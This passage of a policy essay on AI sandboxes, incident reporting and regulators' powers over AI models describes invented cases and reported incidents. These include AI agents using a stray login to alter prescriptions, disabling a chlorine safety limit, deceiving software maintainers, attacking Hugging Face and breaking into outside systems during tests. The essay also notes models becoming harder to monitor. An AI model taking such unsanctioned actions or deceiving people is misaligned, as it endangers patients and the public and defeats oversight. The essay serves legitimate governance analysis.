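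That leaves out a lot. In AISI's July test, the worst agent deceived the maintainers of a software project, not the agent's developer. According to GovAI, state officials said the Hugging Face attack also fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Seven weeks without a compulsory report

A second invented case shows how these rules treat a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A Californian company that develops its own large model enters a national sandbox in the EU with an agent for running waterworks. It is February 2028, and the postponed rules for critical infrastructure already apply. In a sealed simulation, engineers ask the agent to fix a slow pump. The agent does so by switching off the safety limit on chlorine.

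| Date in 2028 | What happens | EU deadline | Californian deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | The agent switches off the chlorine limit in the simulation | None, because there is no serious incident | None, because there is no critical safety incident |
| 22 February | Fifteen days have passed | None | None |
| 6 March | The company believes it has fixed the fault and starts a test at a real waterworks | None for the February finding | None |
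| 20 March | The agent switches off the limit again, and a resident dies | The clock starts | The clock starts, if the state considers this a loss of control |
| 21 March | | | 24-hour notice, if people are still in imminent danger |
| 30 March | | Report of the death | |
| 4 April | | | Full 15-day report |

The EU deadline falls 52 days after the engineers first saw the behaviour. If the regulators receive the February finding at all, they receive it as background to a report about a death.

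Officials supervising the sandbox might have seen the simulation results, in which case the Act would have required adequate mitigation. But no reporting deadline obliged the company to show the results to them. The test plan for the real waterworks might not have mentioned the finding either, since the Act defines such a plan by its objectives, methods, scope and monitoring.

A few other rules come close. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 20 will require companies to tell the authorities when a system presents a risk, whether or not it has harmed anyone. That is the right trigger, but the simulation is probably exempt because of the exclusion for testing before a product reaches the market. Companies that signed the EU code of practice must update their safety report to the AI Office within "a reasonable amount of time" if new evidence seriously undermines their case that a model's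 risks are acceptable. In California, large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but a trial at a customer's waterworks may not count as internal use.

EU device law has a better reporting trigger for events that nearly caused harm, and sandbox plans could borrow it. It covers events that might have caused harm if circumstances had been "less fortunate". That would include the doubled dose, but might not include the waterworks simulation, because no real water was at risk. For findings like that one, the plan can base reporting on the grade that the company and the authority assign in the first hours. Anything given the highest grade, whether it happened on a ward or in a simulation, would go to the sandbox authority within 24 hours and to the other regulators concerned within three days.

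Companies can fairly object that if they must report every alarming test result, those that test most thoroughly will have the most to report, and some may decide to test less. Regulators may also receive more reports than they can read. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. US pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year. It works partly because pilots are safer from punishment if they report, and to get early reports, a sandbox will need to offer similar protection. Limiting the reporting duty to the highest grade would keep the number of reports manageable.

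Reporting alone doesn't guarantee that anyone learns why a system misbehaved. GovAI points out that the EU rules didn't require an independent outside investigation even after OpenAI notified the authorities about Hugging Face.

### The public, and what to hold back

The public is told last. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or extracts from those reports, and the reports must cover incidents. The first report is due a year after the sandbox opens. If a sandbox opens on the deadline of 2 August 2027 and a trial reveals a danger six weeks later, the public may not read about it for almost 11 months. The exit report on a trial becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. The preamble to the November 2026 sandbox rules, which Europalov reproduces, favours wide sharing of results but also tells authorities to respect confidentiality.

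So the public depends largely on companies choosing to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such events. Voluntary disclosure can spread. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, other AI companies disclosed incidents of their own, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). But a company that doesn't disclose an incident may never be asked about it.

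Some findings are dangerous to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

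These weaknesses are a dangerous capability on a very large scale, but the companies reported no harm from them. The incident rules in the EU and California would probably not have required a report. The companies chose whom to tell and in what order.

They had good reasons to withhold the methods. Replacing cryptography takes years, but anyone who read the details could start using them the same week. The statement is still useful because an organisation can move to the newer standards without understanding the attack. A sensible test for any partial disclosure is whether people can use it to protect themselves.

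Some organizations, such as a utility whose meters are too old to run the newer standards, can't switch and don't know whether their algorithm is one of the weak ones. Most outsiders can't check the claims either. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Countries without such a briefing have to trust the claims. The US government, which heard first, breaks codes as well as protecting networks, so it has some reason to want the weaknesses to last.

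Secrecy also gets less useful with time, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favours careful disclosure but warns against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days before they publish. Cryptography needs longer, but the joint statement would still be stronger if it set a date.

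The heart assistant is an easier case. Only the engineers, the authorities and the makers of similar products should see the exact conversation that led it to double a dose, because another hospital's assistant might respond the same way. The public can safely learn that an AI system with a booking login was able to change prescriptions and that a pharmacist caught it. It is also safe to publish which permissions other hospitals should check, and they could do so that afternoon.

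A company may also call a finding too dangerous to publish when it is only embarrassing. The authority should decide what to hold back, record its reasons and set a date for releasing the rest. Since the company can veto publication of the exit report, the authority should get the company's consent to these terms in the sandbox plan, before the trial produces findings the company might want to hide.

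## When the danger lies in a model that other products also use

The start-up that made the heart assistant didn't train the language model inside it. It pays a larger developer for access to the model, which thousands of other products also use to book appointments, pay invoices or answer customers. If the assistant's tendency to use a stray login comes from the model, those products may share it, and pausing the trial protects only the 200 patients taking part.

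EU law regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. An AI system is the finished product, with its instructions, tools and permissions, and is what a sandbox usually tests. Where a company builds its system on somebody else's model, national authorities supervise the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 161*, a passage from the AI Act's original preamble. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for the model itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. So a sandbox authority can find a fault in a model and have no power over the company that could fix it.

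### Finding out which layer is at fault

Engineers can look for the source of the fault by swapping parts. Suppose that during the two-week pause they replay the patient's conversation in the copy of the hospital's systems, 100 times with the original model and 100 times with a rival developer's. The assistant tries to change the prescription 14 times with the original model and never with the rival's. The engineers then remove the start-up's instructions, give the original model the same tools and a plain request, and count 11 attempts in 100.

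These invented results suggest that the model is the main cause. The difference between 14 and 11 could easily be due to chance, so the start-up's instructions probably aren't the main cause, and another product with a similar login could do the same thing. The rival model may do it too, because no attempts in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

The hospital has to fix its login, and the developer will be right to say that its model can't misuse a permission nobody gave it. But the developer can't count on thousands of customers all setting their permissions correctly.

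### What the sandbox authority can do

The quickest remedy is to restrict the product. The authority can insist that the assistant's new login open only the appointments calendar, which helps whichever model the product uses. Switching models takes longer, because the count of clean answers starts again and a pharmacist has to supervise the assistant for another five weeks. The replacement may also share the fault, since models from two developers took unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test.

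Neither change helps the other products, so somebody has to tell the model's developer. The start-up may not want to embarrass its supplier, so it would be better for the authority to send the alert, and for the sandbox plan to allow this from the start. The alert should give the exact version of the model, the tools it had, the number of attempts and failures, and the conversation with the patient's details removed. It should also ask the developer to keep that version available, because nobody could check the result after an unannounced update.

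The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or warn every customer who connects the model to similar tools. But the sandbox authority can't make the developer do any of this, or even reply. The start-up has a little more leverage, because Article 53 of the AI Act requires most developers to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Article 89 lets those companies complain to the AI Office about a developer that breaks the rules.

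Article 88 also allows market surveillance authorities to ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate, though the Commission can refuse. In a country where a different body runs the sandbox, that body will have to persuade the market surveillance authority to ask.

A narrower route applies when an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. Under the original text of Article 75(3), the AI Office can enforce access to that information and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also get advice from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who, according to the European Commission, also alert the AI Office to systemic risks. For a finding of the highest grade, the authority should write to the developer and the AI Office on the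 same day, without waiting for the developer to answer.

### The AI Office's powers over models

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It would normally start by requesting documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model, including its source code.

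The European Commission's *Article 93* contains the strongest measures. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that refuses a request can be fined. Fines for breaking the model rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

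| Measure | National sandbox authority | AI Office or Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the trial | Yes | Only in its own EU-level sandbox |
| Demand documents from the model's developer | Only with the AI Office's help | Yes |
| Test the model | Only through the product, or as an ordinary customer | Yes, with access to the source code |
| Make the developer reduce a systemic risk | No | Yes, after an evaluation |
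| Restrict or recall the model across the EU | No | Yes |

The heart assistant might still not qualify for help. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole. One doubled dose doesn't meet that description, but a tendency to double doses in a model that thousands of products use might, because the Act's definition includes harm to public health that can spread through the companies building on a model. The sandbox authority would have a much stronger case if it could show the behaviour in a second product.

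Oddly, the wording of Article 93 attaches no such condition to restricting or recalling a model. Those measures only have to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would surely expect stronger evidence for a recall than for a new filter. In practice, a recall also can't stop people from using copies they already have if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

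Staffing is another constraint. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to supervise the world's largest developers and answer any national authority that writes to them.

### The sandbox that the AI Office may open

For some products, an EU-level sandbox would put both the product and its underlying model under one supervisor. The amended law allows the AI Office to open such a sandbox for the systems listed in Article 75(1) (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 75* describes two main groups of these systems. The first is systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, and the second is systems that form part of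 very large online platforms or search engines. If a trial in that sandbox revealed a fault in the developer's own model, the AI Office could suspend the trial and start investigating the model without involving another authority.

The heart assistant couldn't enter because its maker uses another company's model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act Market surveillance and control of AI systems* lists exceptions for medical devices, other products under the EU's sectoral safety laws, critical infrastructure, and certain systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The waterworks agent in the second invented case would also stay with a national authority, even though its maker trained the model.

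The priority for smaller companies won't help many of them, because few train general-purpose models and the rest will seldom have an eligible product. They will mostly test in national sandboxes, using models that the national authority has no power over.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers came from accidents in the developers' own laboratories: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into systems during security tests.

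The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients at the time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that in October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese companies had received binding requests too. Bloomberg dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, so they may belong to a later round. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

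In August the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Its security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission followed up with its questions about the companies' incidents and about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk writes. The answer about monitoring matters to sandboxes because a supervisor who relies on a model's written reasoning to spot trouble needs to know if that reasoning is becoming less informative.

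The Commission has so far announced no breach, recall or fine. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman saying in September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

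One reason for caution may be the dispute over whether the Act's exclusion for research and testing covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that treating an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test was "a bit of a stretch". An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

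The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The official's version is easier to defend but protects people less. If the Act applies only once an agent has escaped, a developer with careless containment can carry on until one does and causes damage.

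This dispute matters less for most sandbox findings. The heart assistant isn't on the market yet, but the model inside it is, because the model's developer sells access to thousands of customers. The developer therefore can't argue that the model hasn't been released. The question is harder when a trial uses an unreleased model.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Governments can also examine a model before other companies build on it. Britain and the US have done this mainly by agreement with developers. In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements, but the announcement gave it no power to block a release. Britain's AISI can warn the developer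 and ministers about a dangerous model, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

Evaluators don't all get the same access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets evaluators put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning.
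- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole model and lets evaluators retrain it.

Outside evaluators often get only the first. They also get little technical information and can't verify much of it. The time they get ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

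A week may be too short to design a new test, run it, find the mistakes in it and run it again. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper and longer access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. But such access also gives more people the chance to leak a company's secrets or misuse an unprotected model. The researchers think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and logs of everything an auditor opens.

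Access by agreement also depends on the developer's home government. The Trump administration had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. It has since reversed that decision, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which carries Reuters' account of the Telegraph story, adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The reversal allows American developers to share their models with Britain again but does not require them to.

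### Should a government be able to stop a model?

Voluntary access has advantages. A developer that knows the evaluators can't block its product has less reason to hide an awkward result, and may let them in earlier. For the July test, AISI had models with the developers' cyberattack filters switched off. A company facing a possible ban might have refused to provide them. Britain would also struggle to force an American company to hand over an unreleased model, because the company could delay its British launch instead.

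A legal power to stop a model could also do harm. If the Commission recalled the heart assistant's model, thousands of other products would fail or quickly need a new model, and people depend on some of them. A mistaken recall would be far more disruptive than a mistaken pause in one hospital. For the stray login, it would be better to require a warning to customers and a block on the model changing medical records. It would be better to keep a recall for a danger that narrower measures can't contain.

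A voluntary agreement is weakest when evaluators find something the developer doesn't want to hear. The developer may have a launch date and a rival a few weeks behind. Virkkunen said in October that global competition is so fierce that companies don't seem to spend enough time and resources on testing their models, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE s'inquiète d'une course à l'IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026). She also told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That is sensible advice, but a voluntary agreement doesn't require the company to follow it.

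Voluntary access is probably the better way to find dangers before release, but regulators also need a legal power to deal with dangers a developer won't fix. That power may also encourage cooperation, because developers have more reason to volunteer documents to an office that can demand them. The evidence for this is thin, since the Commission has not yet restricted any model. More than three months after sending its first formal requests, it was still reading the replies. A sandbox authority that reports a dangerous model to the Commission should therefore keep its own restrictions in place and warn the other hospitals itself.

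## How far anyone may rely on an informal assurance

In week three of the heart assistant's trial, before anything had gone wrong, the start-up's founder phoned an official at the sandbox authority to ask how it was going. The official had read two weeks of results and said the test looked fine. The founder passed this on to her investors and the hospital, giving anyone who had been thinking of checking the booking login a reason not to.

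The official's remark was an informal assurance, a statement that others rely on although it is neither a binding decision nor a verified finding. Companies give them too. After the doubled dose, for example, the start-up tells the authority that it has searched the logs and found no other altered prescriptions, and for a day or two the authority has little else to rely on.

Regulators quite often promise a company some protection from penalties for what it has already done, but they almost never promise that a test may continue after it has revealed a serious danger. Courts are unlikely to read such a promise into an informal remark.

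### What UK regulators promise

A regulator's assurances can range from a comment on the phone to an order that changes the rules. The table ranks them roughly by legal force, weakest first. Its examples come from the FCA and the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

| Instrument | UK example | What the regulator promises | What the promise leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
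| Conversation | FCA informal steer; ICO innovation advice | An official's early view | Any commitment to stick to that view |
| Published guidance | FCA guidance | No action over conduct that the FCA considers in line with guidance current at the time | The facts of a particular product |
| Individual guidance | FCA written guidance to one firm | To treat the firm as having complied with the rule in question | Changed circumstances, and customers' claims |
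| Comfort statement | ICO sandbox statements | No immediate enforcement over an inadvertent breach during the trial; at the end, that the ICO saw no sign of a breach | A finding that the product is lawful |
| No-action letter | FCA no enforcement action letter | No disciplinary action over the agreed test | Anything after the test, and customers' claims |
| Waiver | FCA waiver or modification | That a rule doesn't apply, or applies in a changed form | Acts of Parliament, and every other rule |

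A firm can rely on the FCA's individual guidance, but the FCA's rulebook makes the extent of that right depend on how formal the question and answer were, and on whether the firm supplied all the relevant information. A founder who asks how things are going therefore has little right to rely on the answer. If she had sent a list of the assistant's permissions and asked whether a named rule allowed them, she would have had a much better claim, and might have discovered the problem while drawing up the list.

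The FCA designed its no enforcement action letters for sandbox tests for which neither guidance nor a waiver is suitable. A firm that deals openly with the FCA, keeps to the agreed test and treats its customers fairly can expect no disciplinary action over unexpected problems. A waiver goes further because it removes the rule itself. The FCA can grant one only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or wouldn't achieve its purpose, and only if the waiver wouldn't harm the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers.

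The ICO can't waive data protection law, so it instead issues a statement of comfort at the end of a trial, which covers only what it saw in the information the company supplied. Despite its place in the table, this statement gives a company less assurance than the FCA's individual guidance, which commits the FCA to a reading of a particular rule. A company should judge how far it can rely on a document by its wording, not its title.

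Britain has also tried giving advice without any trial. In April 2024, the FCA, the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority opened the AI and Digital Hub as a one-year pilot. A company whose question concerned at least two of them could submit it once and get a joint reply. The Hub relaxed no rules, and its advice didn't bind the regulators. They published case studies based on their answers for other companies to learn from.

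Like other advice schemes, the Hub knew only what a company told it. The start-up could have asked it about data protection and consumer law, but not about medicines regulation, because the medicines regulator wasn't a member.

### When courts hold a regulator to its word

To hold an authority to its word under EU law, a company has to show that it had a legitimate expectation, meaning that an authorised source gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. "The test looks fine" isn't precise, because it mentions neither the login nor any rule. It isn't unconditional either, because the official was plainly talking about the results so far.

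A better-worded assurance might still not protect a company. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that nobody can rely on an expectation that conflicts with a clear provision of EU law, even if a national authority encouraged it. The AI Act requires adequate mitigation of significant risks, so an official has no power to promise that a company may leave such a risk unmitigated.

The Court of Justice was also strict about penalties. In *Schenker* (2013), it held that Austrian freight companies that had fixed prices could be fined for breaking EU competition law, even though lawyers had advised them that their arrangement was lawful and an Austrian court had classed it as a minor cartel under national law. Sandbox participants are better off because the AI Act protects them from some fines if they act in good faith.

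English courts ask whether a promise was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The phrase comes from the MFK Underwriting case, reported in 1990. Investors had informally asked tax officials how the Inland Revenue would treat certain bonds. The Revenue later taxed the bonds more heavily than the investors expected, and they lost their case. The court said that anyone who wants to hold officials to an answer must put "all his cards face upwards on the table", make clear that they want a considered ruling and explain how they plan to use it. The founder did none of this, and she couldn't have told officials what the login opened because she didn't know.

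A strong enough public interest can override even a clear promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), however, the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could live in a particular building for life, which the authority had later decided to close. The authority had made the promise to only a few people, about something that mattered enormously to them, and keeping it would mainly cost money. The public interest in breaking a promise to let a dangerous test continue would be stronger, because patients could die if the test went on.

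American law is harsher on the company, which would have to argue estoppel, a doctrine that stops people from going back on a statement after somebody has been harmed by relying on it. Estoppel works fairly often against private parties but very rarely against the government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him out-of-date information, and he lost six months of payments by following it. The Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't have money that Congress hadn't authorised. It also observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

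The court left open whether such a claim might ever succeed. Lower courts usually look for serious misconduct by the official, and a hopeful remark on the phone is far less serious than that. Defendants have a better chance against criminal charges, where they can sometimes argue that an official told them their conduct was legal. Congress can also protect reliance by statute.

So the start-up couldn't rely on the phone call to justify further testing under any of these systems. The call may still help explain why the start-up hadn't stopped earlier, so both sides have good reason to keep a note of what the official had seen and said.

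### Upstart's no-action letter

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, gave an early formal assurance about an AI product to Upstart, which runs a platform for banks that make personal loans. Upstart's model uses information such as education and employment history to approve loans and set interest rates. This could help people with short credit histories, but it could also lead to discrimination, because the college a person attended can be a rough guide to their race.

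In September 2017, Upstart received the CFPB's first no-action letter, which concerned the federal law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB explained at the time that such a letter meant staff had "no present intention" to recommend action. In the letter itself, the CFPB (2017) added that it might still supervise or investigate Upstart. In return, Upstart sent the CFPB information about its model every quarter, according to its renewal application (Upstart, 2020).

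In 2019, the CFPB published a comparison, supplied by Upstart, in which the company's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one and charged 16% lower rates on average. The next year, the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, requested quotes for imaginary applicants who differed only in where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method. Both comparisons could be right, because a model can lend to more people overall and still treat some of them unfairly.

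The second letter, in November 2020, was stronger. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), it was to last 36 months, and this time the agency itself, not only its staff, committed not to act on the stated facts. Upstart had to test whether its model disadvantaged particular groups and look for less discriminatory versions. The letter also addressed unforeseen dangers more directly than most sandbox documents do, by allowing the CFPB to end it if the product didn't perform as anticipated, including if consumers were harmed by risks that Upstart hadn't identified in its application.

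Upstart also agreed with the campaign group and a civil rights organisation to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor the model's fairness. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. A lender may be able to justify such a gap legally if no fairer model would work as well. The monitor and Upstart couldn't agree on whether a fairer alternative was accurate enough to use, and the monitoring ended in 2024 without settling the question.

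The letter had ended by then. It required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them, and on 13 April 2022 the company said it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB asked for time to evaluate them. Upstart asked to end the letter instead so that it could respond quickly to changes in the market, and the agency agreed that June. The agency's announcement contains no finding that the model or the new variables were unfair.

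The duty to report changes worked, because the CFPB heard about the variables before borrowers were exposed to them. But the duty lasted only as long as Upstart wanted the letter. The company's bank partners had made 1.3 million loans the year before, so it had a lot to gain from moving quickly and could evidently operate without the assurance. A sandbox authority should put the duty to report changes in the sandbox plan, so that it still applies if the company gives up its letter. The authority should also commit to a date for its answer, because a slow review gives companies more reason to give up their letters.

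### Payactiv's sandbox approval

Payactiv lets employees collect earned wages before payday and recovers the money from their next pay packet. If this counts as credit, the Truth in Lending Act requires the company to disclose the cost in a set way. In December 2020, the CFPB approved the product for two years under its sandbox policy.

The CFPB's *Approval Order* gave Payactiv much stronger legal protection than Upstart had from its letter. It provided a safe harbour from liability for anything Payactiv did in good faith "in conformity with this Approval Order". The protection came from the Act itself, so it also applied to lawsuits by customers, and it continues to cover past conduct after the agency withdraws an approval. Upstart's letter restrained only the CFPB, so borrowers and other authorities could still take Upstart to court.

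But the order covered only the product that Payactiv had described, and it wasn't an endorsement. Ninety-six organisations and individuals wrote to the CFPB in October 2021 to criticise the approval and urge the agency to regulate products like Payactiv's as credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). On 3 June 2022, the CFPB told Payactiv that it was considering ending the order because the company had wrongly suggested in public statements that the agency endorsed its products.

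On 21 June, Payactiv told the CFPB that it planned to change its fees. The change would have required a modified order, so the company asked the CFPB to end the existing one, and the agency did so on 30 June. Because the order formally ended at the company's request and not as a punishment for the statements, nobody can tell whether the agency would have carried out its threat.

Outsiders easily misread such documents even when nobody is boasting. Bloomberg Law's *Earned Wage Access Firm Payactiv Loses CFPB Special Treatment* (2022) called the order a no-action letter, which is a weaker instrument. The CFPB's termination order for Upstart also addressed the risk that the public might misconstrue that company's letter, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported in *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The hospital faced a similar risk when the heart assistant's founder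 told it that the authority was happy. She quoted the official accurately, but the hospital could not know that the official had never seen the list of logins.

The CFPB rescinded its no-action letter and compliance assistance sandbox policies, effective 30 September 2022. It had decided that they didn't achieve their purpose of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers, and that they fell short on transparency and on involving outsiders, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB rescinds no-action letter and compliance assistance sandbox policies* (2022). It published new versions of both in January 2025, but its leadership then changed, and in May it withdrew 67 guidance documents. A company that wants either kind of assurance now should first ask whether the agency still grants it.

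### When the regulator relies on the company

Cruise left out something many of its employees knew. A company can also give a regulator the wrong answer after an honest search, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had found the first three incidents. On 27 July it notified two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the break-ins, but it couldn't reach the third. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

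That account came quickly, but much of it later had to be revised. Anthropic had dated the earliest incidents to April, but in August it found a fourth, from January. In that incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task. The July search had missed it because the AI agent Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked some.

Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described both an operational failure and two alignment problems. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

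In July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which was encouraging. But when researchers later reran the model from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original result may have been luck.

The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July had all happened, but its claims about how far back the problem went, why it happened and whether newer models were better did not hold up. A regulator that receives a report like this should read "we found three" as "there were at least three" and treat the explanation as provisional. It should also avoid punishing the company for correcting its report. If Anthropic had waited until it was certain, the affected organisations would have learned of the break-ins weeks or months later.

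The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* raises the harder problem that duties to report an incident begin when the company knows about it, and finding out can be very expensive. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so the company had no duty to report it during that time. A sandbox plan can deal with this by requiring a search within a fixed time after any finding of the highest grade.

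The authority then needs to know how well the search worked. To test this, someone outside the search team can hide 30 invented cases of misuse in a copy of the logs. If the search finds all 30, it probably misses no more than about 10% of similar cases, by the 3/*n* shortcut.

This check wouldn't have caught Anthropic's mistake, because the missing transcripts weren't among those searched. To catch a mistake like that, the authority needs a count from another source. If the hospital's server recorded 3,100 answers from the heart assistant and the start-up has searched 2,900, somebody should find the other 200 before anyone says that the rest of the patients are safe.

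### What an outside reviewer adds

Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the review was useful before METR had read any of it. A company that has to hand over a complete set of records has a strong reason to check that none are missing.

Under their agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first stage lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. These terms provide much of what METR had said such investigations need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted to run the models itself, read complete transcripts and interview staff. On 23 November, METR's *Updates* page listed no report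 on the incidents, although the page omits some of METR's work. Until METR reports, others can rely on the fact that it is investigating, but that doesn't confirm Anthropic's account.

METR has also reviewed other parts of Anthropic's work on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much more access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but the reviewers could disclose that it had done so.

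A company could truthfully call its work "independently reviewed" in any of these cases. Before relying on the phrase, a sandbox authority should ask what the reviewer could see and whether the company could change or block the result. The authority should also have the right to read the unredacted review, because it can protect trade secrets and may have to decide whether patients can safely resume using the product.

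### Wording for an assurance that can lapse

An assurance should list the facts it relies on and end automatically when any of them stops being true. The CFPB's second letter to Upstart came close to this, but the agency still had to decide to end the assurance. Automatic lapse is safer because the system doesn't keep running under the assurance while the agency decides.

Making an assurance depend on a list of facts can also be unfair to the company. The heart assistant's login opened the prescription system from the first day, so an assurance that relied on a restricted login would never have been in force, and the start-up wouldn't have known. The solution is to end the permission to test immediately but protect the company from penalties for anything it did before it knew, or should have known, that something had changed. The list should contain only facts that matter for safety. Otherwise,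 correcting a spelling mistake in the assistant's instructions could halt the trial.

A lawyer would need to adapt this version for the heart assistant to national law:

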